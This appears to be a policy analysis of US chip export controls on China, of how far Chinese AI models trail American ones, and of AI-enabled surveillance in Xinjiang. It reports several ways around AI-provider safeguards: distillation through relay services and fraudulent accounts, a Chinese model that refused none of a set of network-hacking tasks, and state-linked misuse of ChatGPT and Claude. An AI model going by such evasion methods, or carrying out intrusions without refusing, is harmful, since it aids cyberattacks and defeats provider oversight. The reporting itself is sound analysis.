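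By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who was running the company in Huang's absence, gave no reason for the halt and had no plans to resume shipments.

Beijing probably limits imports of American chips to protect Huawei and make Chinese companies less reliant on American technology. When it refused Nvidia's weaker H20 in 2025, McGuire thought this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Yet Beijing also restricted the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. It could be holding out for Blackwell, but that seems less likely after a year of shortage.

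Beijing could reverse this policy quickly. If 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, approving their import would give Chinese companies as much compute as about eight months of Huawei's expected production. Forecasts of China's weakness therefore depend partly on whether Beijing keeps the policy.

### Arguments for and against selling

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep building on Nvidia's chips and software. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also said Washington had to resume some chip sales to get China to restart exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The rare earths argument doesn't depend on AI. If China can stop American car factories by withholding magnets, selling it some older chips may be a reasonable concession.

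Evidence from 2026 counts against the dependence argument, which requires China to buy large numbers of chips. Beijing has let in only enough to ease the shortage a little. Chinese companies get some help from Nvidia, while Huawei keeps most of the customers it can supply. Nvidia might have done better if sales had never stopped, but there is no way to test that.

Lost revenue is a weaker argument against the chip restrictions than it used to be. China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, which had still more than doubled in a year. The company would like the Chinese market back but doesn't need it to pay for research.

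McGuire opposes sales mainly because they would shrink the American lead in compute, but he also worries about competition abroad. Chinese cloud companies have too few chips to build large data centres in other countries, which leaves that market to American companies. Under the January rule, the department still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned sites outside China, which addresses part of his worry. But chips sold for use in China could free Huawei's own chips for export.

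His argument is strongest if sales reach millions of chips. The roughly 130,000 chips that Nvidia may have sold amount to less than two months of Huawei's output, and would not change the forecasts much. China has probably gained several times as much through smuggling and renting.

### Data that would show whether the restrictions hold

Nvidia's next quarterly results will show whether licensed sales have resumed, and Hong Kong's trade statistics might show whether the stored chips have moved to the mainland. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute, as estimated, the Commerce Department should receive applications covering hundreds of thousands of chips by the February deadline for data centres. If it receives only a few, either the estimate is too high or many operators are ignoring the rule.

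Huawei's products provide another way to check how well the restrictions hold. Engineers can take apart new Ascend chips to see who made the logic and memory. If Huawei is still selling large numbers of the 910C in mid-2027, either its stockpiles of foreign-made parts were larger than analysts thought or it has found new suppliers.

Smuggling is the hardest to measure, but black-market prices would give some indication of it. If a banned Nvidia server costs much more in China than in the United States, smugglers are having trouble meeting demand. If the price gap shrank, that would suggest the controls are failing, unless Chinese demand had also fallen. Investigators could also check the serial numbers of servers sold to companies such as Megaspeed against the machines running in their data centres.

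## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese companies have far fewer chips than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. Estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to about nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because people use different tests and report the gap in different units. For example, two models can be 3% apart in score and four months apart in time.

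The table shows recent results on five comparisons. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two of them.

| Comparison | Date | American result | Chinese result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, based on users' votes | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview: 1,464 |
| ExploitBench, a hacking test | July 2026 | Average of top models: 76.2% | Kimi K3: 32.2% |
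| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 163 | Kimi K3: 158 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 |

### Users' votes

Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into model ratings like those used in chess. Stanford University's AI Index used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

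The percentage means very little because only the difference in points between two Arena scores matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the votes would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. By the formula used for chess ratings, a lead of 39 points means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the same preference for OpenAI's GPT-5 over GPT-5 mini, a smaller version that does quite a bit worse on some tests. Users may not notice a difference that matters a lot in harder work.

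Kimi K3 did even better with Arena's users in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model came first in front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that visitors see. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking.

### Benchmark scores

On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the American leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The index combines several benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that testers can mark. At the end of October Artificial Analysis revised it, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version ranked twelfth on the new one, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur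 writing on 凤凰网, thinks the new version exposes weaknesses that older tests missed.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also supports Qi. It put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, or accidentally include the test's answers in the training data.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to work as an agent, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

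After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the two countries' top models at about 3%, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports this figure but does not explain how the analysts calculated it. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November and claimed that it rivals the leading American models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index in December, so Qwen4-Max either scored no better or was not yet in the ranking.

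### How 3% can equal four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 163 on the index and Kimi K3 scores 158, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead. The report puts the best American model of January 2025, 17 months before Fable 5, at about 142.

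Gap in points: 163 − 158 = 5, or 3% of 163

American progress: (163 − 142) ÷ 17 ≈ 1.2 points a month

Gap in time: 5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4 months

American companies raised the top score on this index by only 15% in those 17 months, so a gap of 3% is about a quarter of that gain.

The blogger scaling01 checked the lag more directly, by finding the American models that had scored just above and just below K3, and got 4.4 to 5.3 months using a lower, preliminary score for K3. The same method gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' older index, more than half of which was agent tasks and short coding problems.

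### Raschka's count in days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the first public release of a closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026.

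By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so China looks closest just after one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models but trails the best closed ones.

In June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend in one index and projected that open models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026. Raschka put the lag on that date at 93 days. Dborin had also looked at 18 benchmarks on which the lag had held steady at just under five months, and these turned out to be the better guide.

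Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its average for open-weight models since January 2026 is four months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, which fits Raschka's result for K3.1 Pro but is shorter than both of Epoch AI's averages. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may end up nine months behind, the highest recent figure.

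### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) generally finds a larger gap than commercial rankings do. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American leaders, based on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, including two benchmarks that DeepSeek could not have trained on. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model most comparable on price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, but its use of private tests is a good reason to take the result seriously.

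In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the scores in the table above. CAISI warned that its estimate of K3's hacking ability was less certain than its estimates for other models, because it came from this one benchmark of 41 tasks.

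K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better on a different test. In December the British institute found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated corporate networks. Each successful attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks (Martin 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, so Chinese models could still be several months behind. But the result makes K3's poor score in July a bad guide to what Chinese models can do now.

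### Models that American companies keep back

Raschka uses public release dates, but American companies often have stronger models before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index. Public release dates therefore put the American frontier at this level three and a half months after Anthropic reached it internally.

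In July scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027. K3.1 Pro may have done so by November, since it scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If so, China caught up about seven months after Mythos Preview's limited release and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff got access, both far longer than 64 days. But Chinese companies also use their models privately before release, so the gap between the two countries' best private models is probably somewhat smaller.

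Holding a model back has another effect. Competitors can't learn from the answers of a model they can't use.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, such as programming problems, and filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. The developer then trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers, token by token. The stronger model needed a lot of trial and error to learn to solve these problems, but the weaker one can skip much of it because it starts with worked solutions.

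Distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad ones. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters came much closer to R1 on both.

American companies restrict access from China, so developers there use relay services known as transfer stations, which forward requests and hide their origin. Anthropic says that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to hold at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP's report lists at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these numbers, and they cover different periods.

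On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to show that Chinese organisations are getting better at distillation.

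According to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. The Chinese companies published those models for others to use, so this differs somewhat from the American complaint, which is about false accounts.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames unauthorised distillation for much of China's progress and also wants tighter export controls. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and notes that American researchers recognise many Chinese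 innovations as genuine.

Epoch AI's position falls between these. It suggests that distillation could let a company match a stronger model's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Developers still have to do a lot of their own trial-and-error training, particularly for models that reason through long problems.

Anthropic reports enough exchanges for distillation to matter. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, Moonshot would have got about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.2 billion. About 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. But labs with more exchanges don't always have better models. Alibaba had over eight times as many as Moonshot, and Moonshot's model ranks higher.

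K3.1 Pro's hacking results are also hard to explain by copying alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in July that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking, presumably because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. Anthropic restricts Mythos even more tightly, yet K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, matched Mythos on the British test. Moonshot probably developed much of that ability itself, unless it found a way around the restrictions.

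Better evidence may come from American companies' attempts to stop distillation. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If other Chinese companies slow down too, distillation probably mattered more than Chan thinks.

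### Why so little compute goes so far

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the gap between individual American and Chinese companies can be larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. It seems odd that Chinese models would trail American ones by only a few months despite such a difference.

Part of the explanation is that AI improves so quickly. Suppose that each company's training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make every unit of compute three times as useful. These are rough assumptions, but not far from the rates of recent years. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a company with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once its own has grown tenfold:

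log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

If distillation and copied methods make the follower's compute go three times as far, its shortage is only 3.3-fold:

log 3.3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.48 years, or 6 months

Most analysts estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. The calculation assumes that the shortage stays the same and that copying keeps working. People who disagree about 2027 mostly disagree about one of these assumptions.

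**Following may take less compute than leading.** AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and followers can skip some that failed. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because leaders also copy followers, and companies like Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs.

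If this view is right, the lag should stay at roughly three to six months in 2027, and a Chinese model should reach Fable 5.2's current score of 368 on the Progress Index by about May. China would not take the lead, because once it caught up it would have nobody to follow. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. Chinese companies would soon run out of new American work to copy, so the answer depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

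**The shortage may limit how many people can use Chinese models more than it limits how good they are.** DeepSeek's limits on access to R1 in early 2025 may have been an early sign. Open weights help because other companies can run the models on their own hardware. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, more than any other model there.

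In that case Chinese models should stay close on benchmarks in 2027, while Chinese companies ration access, raise prices or turn away large customers. This could eventually affect quality too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest as mainly economic, because AI revenue pays for further investment. Training and use are also getting harder to separate. In trial-and-error training a model generates huge numbers of answers, and an agent that works for hours uses a lot of compute on a single task. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost ground on the revised Intelligence Index partly because the new version includes more long agent tasks.

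**The shortage may not have had its full effect yet.** Chinese companies developed their current models while they could still stockpile, smuggle and rent foreign chips in large numbers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the compute gap had probably not changed much, which would explain why the lag had not grown either. American companies are now opening much larger data centres, and the rule on renting chips abroad took effect only in November. In the calculation above, a shortage that grew from tenfold to thirtyfold would raise the lag from 6 months to 11, even if copying helped as much as before.

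If this view is right, the lag should be nine months or more by late 2027, and no Chinese model should reach 368 before about August. Its supporters can already point to the delay of GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter said may not come out until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. K3.1 Pro's short lag is weak evidence against a delayed effect, because Moonshot finished the model before the November rule began.

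## What an AI lead would add to control inside China

Some people worry about a Chinese AI lead mainly because of what the Communist Party could do with it at home. Dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch the population and enforce orders. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 60. At that ratio China would need about 23 million. People can also refuse orders. When the party sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city.

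AI might solve both problems for a ruler. Software could watch everyone cheaply and pick out likely dissidents before they had done anything. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse orders. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a dictator with superintelligence could check every citizen for disloyalty and police the country with obedient robots, removing nearly everything that ended earlier dictatorships. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that new technology could help a totalitarian government survive indefinitely.

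Specialists on Chinese surveillance usually claim less. Xiao Qiang's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) describes facial recognition and data analysis as tools the authorities already use to monitor and assess citizens. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, Weber says such technologies could strengthen the party's rule and spread repression to other countries. The National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, published Weber's report.

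### The Xinjiang police platform

The best-documented Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), used by police and other officials in Xinjiang, a far-western region home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities began mass detentions there in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number of people held in "political education" camps at up to a million. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the IJOP phone app and reverse engineered it with the Berlin security company Cure53. They could not log in or see the central system, so they inferred part of what it does.

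The IJOP begins by collecting data, some of it from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and devices that record which phones are nearby. Officials enter much of the rest through an app. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes, and the app prompts them to record details such as a resident's height, blood type and religious practice. They also check phones for 51 "suspicious" tools, including WhatsApp.

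The system then links these records to each person's national identity number, so that a card shown at a checkpoint, a phone passing a sensor and a car stopping for petrol become a single history of that person's movements.

The system then searches for anything classed as abnormal. Much of this seems to rely on simple if-then rules. If someone is driving a car registered to another person, for example, the system prompts an official to investigate. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom use their front door, have stopped using a smartphone or have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods, but suspected that it was cruder than officials claimed.

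Finally, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official questions the person or their relatives and reports whether they seem suspicious. The platform can also send warnings to checkpoints. One woman said police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it had come preinstalled, and she sent the phone's receipt, but they took him to a camp anyway. The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so their superiors can identify anyone who is stalling.

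Leaked police bulletins give an idea of the scale. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four parts of southern Xinjiang, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). Police detained 706 of them as criminal suspects and sent 15,683 to "education and training", together 67% of those flagged. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, as The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports.

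Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists 4,122 people who had each used a single identity card to open and close an account at least three times. Any ordinary database could produce such a list.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, and said the centres were for vocational training and preventing terrorism. Xinjiang has had terrorist attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. But most of the behaviour on the app's lists has no clear connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that catching terrorists was not the system's main purpose.

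Elsewhere in China, officials present surveillance as ordinary public safety, as Yan (2026) does in *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. Cameras help police solve crimes, and many Chinese people probably approve of them for that reason. It is hard to know how many, because criticising the police can be dangerous.

### Xinjiang and Tibet since 2019

Later evidence comes mainly from purchasing records, since independent researchers can't work freely in Xinjiang. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington research group, examined 346,298 of them from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that more than 130,000 came from Xinjiang and covered 2020 to 2025. One phrase in the records describes identifying "Non-Han Persons", people outside China's ethnic majority,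 and raising an alarm. The records show what officials wanted to buy but reveal little about how well it works.

Some of the technology is foreign. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) cites Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 that mention American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects across the region. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data* describes how police in Tibet use a data platform built on American software to pursue people for moderate religious and cultural activity. The French company Thales sold fingerprint and palm-print systems to the Hong Kong police.

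### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the main quantitative evidence that such technology reduces dissent. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

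Police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies), facial recognition purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This makes it difficult to measure whether the purchases work. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes unrest. The economists got around this by using local weather, which affects whether people in a prefecture protest when others are protesting elsewhere in China. From 18 measurements of conditions such as rain and thunder, they calculated how much unrest to expect from the weather alone. They then checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where police already had more AI.

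It did. These figures show how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it:

Average amount of police AI: 0.92

One standard deviation more police AI: 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

The extra AI therefore cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and by more than half where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies like hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local government. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which supports the idea that AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on.

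Prefectures with more AI may have differed in ways the study didn't measure, because the AI purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random. The basic estimate of 0.23 also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although it meets that standard in some versions with more controls. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Cutting such incidents by a quarter is a real gain for local officials, but it is little evidence of whether the party would survive a national crisis. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

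They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The economists think this could become a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime pays for more AI. The cycle is plausible for facial recognition because police can give companies huge numbers of pictures of faces. Language models are less likely to benefit, since street video isn't useful for training a model to write code.

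### Language models in censorship and policing

Older censorship software searched for banned words, and people evaded it with puns and pictures. Language models can often detect the meaning behind these. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Chinese state uses such models. It was written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, says in a press release that it supported the work (*HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025).

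ASPI tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several levels. A company can, for instance, remove material from the training data, train the model to avoid a subject, or run a separate filter over its answers. In the interview *The state is using generative AI to engineer reality through informational gaslighting*, Ryan said that Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot both censored or altered their descriptions of such images. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove much of the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, but most people in China use the official apps.

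The police uses are more ambitious. CNN's *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025) cites ASPI as saying that the authorities use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as an incident develops and reviews the recordings of any it misses in order to improve. Other Chinese institutions have proposed versions that combine street cameras, noise sensors, social media and reports from social services. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report: May 2026* discusses profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public.

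A patent is only a plan, and sellers of surveillance systems tend to exaggerate. At a police exhibition in Beijing, companies advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation" (Albee Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). A camera can estimate someone's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, but there is no good evidence that it can read motives. More modest uses are easier to believe. Researchers linked to the police have built AI tools to sort illegal and sensitive material from the dark web, a hidden part of the internet (Zhang Tong, 2026, *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*).

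American AI companies have seen some of this work on their own services. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security agencies. OpenAI believed it ran on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that misused Claude, according to Human Rights in China's report for that month. Outsiders can't check either company's account records, but if the reports are right, people working for the Chinese state found American models useful enough to risk discovery.

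Although AI helps censors, it also helps the party's opponents write more. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that cheap, convincing AI-written text could threaten the party's leadership, according to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

### False alarms

Predicting dissent is much harder than recognising a face, because dissidents are rare. Suppose 100,000 out of a billion adults will organise a protest in the next year, and a system that examines everyone flags 90% of these organisers. The table shows how the results depend on how often the system flags other people by mistake.

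| Other people wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 10 million | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 1 million | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 47% |

Even a system that correctly cleared 99% of ordinary people would produce 111 false alarms for every protest organiser it found. A real system would probably do worse, because so few people organise protests that there is little data to train on. Its mistakes would also be hard to discover, because if police detain someone who would never have protested, nothing happens afterwards to show that the system was wrong.

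Better AI could reduce false alarms. A language model might read the messages of everyone flagged in the first row and clear 99% of those flagged by mistake, leaving 100,000 false alarms. But this works only if the model makes different mistakes from the first system. If both flag people for an interest in religion, the second check will clear very few religious people.

False alarms may not matter much to the police. If checking each of the 10 million took one official a day, 40,000 officials could do it in a year, and China has around two million police. Within days, officials in Xinjiang detained most of the people the platform had flagged, which left little time to check the suspicions. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Urumqi had searched 1.2 million phones for banned files and found matches on about 1,400. More than half of the matching files seemed to be ordinary religious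 material.

A government that wants to frighten a whole population can accept many errors, and may even find them useful. But if obedient people get into trouble as often as disobedient ones, people have less reason to obey.

### Cheap tools or the best models

The system in Xinjiang used simple rules, a great many officials and the technology of 2017. Few of its uses of AI would need a frontier model today. Reading everyone's messages sounds as if it would take enormous computing power, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a billion people each send 100 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens. That comes to 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, and an H100 running at 30% of its top speed does about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a day:

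2 × 10¹² tokens × 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations a day

1.5 × 10²³ ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2,900 H100s

Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so this would take less than 0.2% of them. A smaller model would need fewer. Export controls are therefore very unlikely to stop China from reading its citizens' messages.

Compute matters more if the AI has to reason about each person. An AI case officer that followed someone's life, compared sources and planned how to influence that person might use 100,000 tokens a day. Doing this for a billion people would take at least 145,000 H100s, and probably several times as many, because chips generate text more slowly than they process it. China could hardly spare that many at present. But covering a million suspects would take only a few hundred, so a chip shortage would protect ordinary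 citizens from this kind of attention much more than it would protect activists.

Stronger models would probably do such work better. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026. Among other things, the law bans parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Software enforcing that ban would have to understand private conversations in several languages, which is much harder than matching faces.

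Even so, the party doesn't need to be ahead of the United States to control its own people, because they aren't a rival state with better models. If a certain level of AI is enough to run a good surveillance system, China can have one once it reaches that level, and trailing the United States by six months would delay it by six months. A lead would help mainly against tools that foreigners build to get around Chinese censorship.

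### Divided databases and exaggerated powers

China's surveillance is also less unified than people often assume. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 purchasing notices from 2004 to 2020 and described coordination as "partial at best". In the Xinjiang app, officials searching for a missing person can record that the person has left the region. This is a small sign of limited coordination, because the option would be unnecessary if the platform had access to police data from the rest of China.

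Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in the RAND study *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, find that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security but still has not unified the agencies that do the work. They see AI as a workaround that gives leaders in Beijing a better view without reorganising the bureaucracy. Language models may be quite good at this, since they can match records that different offices keep in different formats. Rinaldi and Mei also warn of new vulnerabilities. Theft is an obvious risk, as in 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people.

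Foreign reporting has often made Chinese surveillance sound more advanced than it is. The social credit system, for example, is mostly a collection of blacklists and official records, many of them about companies. It has no national score, although many articles described it as a single AI-generated score for every citizen. A typical punishment is a ban on buying plane tickets for someone who ignores a court order to pay a debt. Some cities tried giving residents points, usually with minor consequences.

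Chinese officials also exaggerate what their surveillance can do. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports that people picked out by hand the photographs of jaywalkers shown on billboards, which seemed to demonstrate automatic recognition. The exaggeration may have worked anyway, because people who think the cameras see everything will be more careful. The technology has improved a lot since then.

In June 2022, officials in Henan province changed the Covid health codes of 1,317 people to red, mostly to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The codes ran on ordinary phone software, and people needed them to enter public places. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

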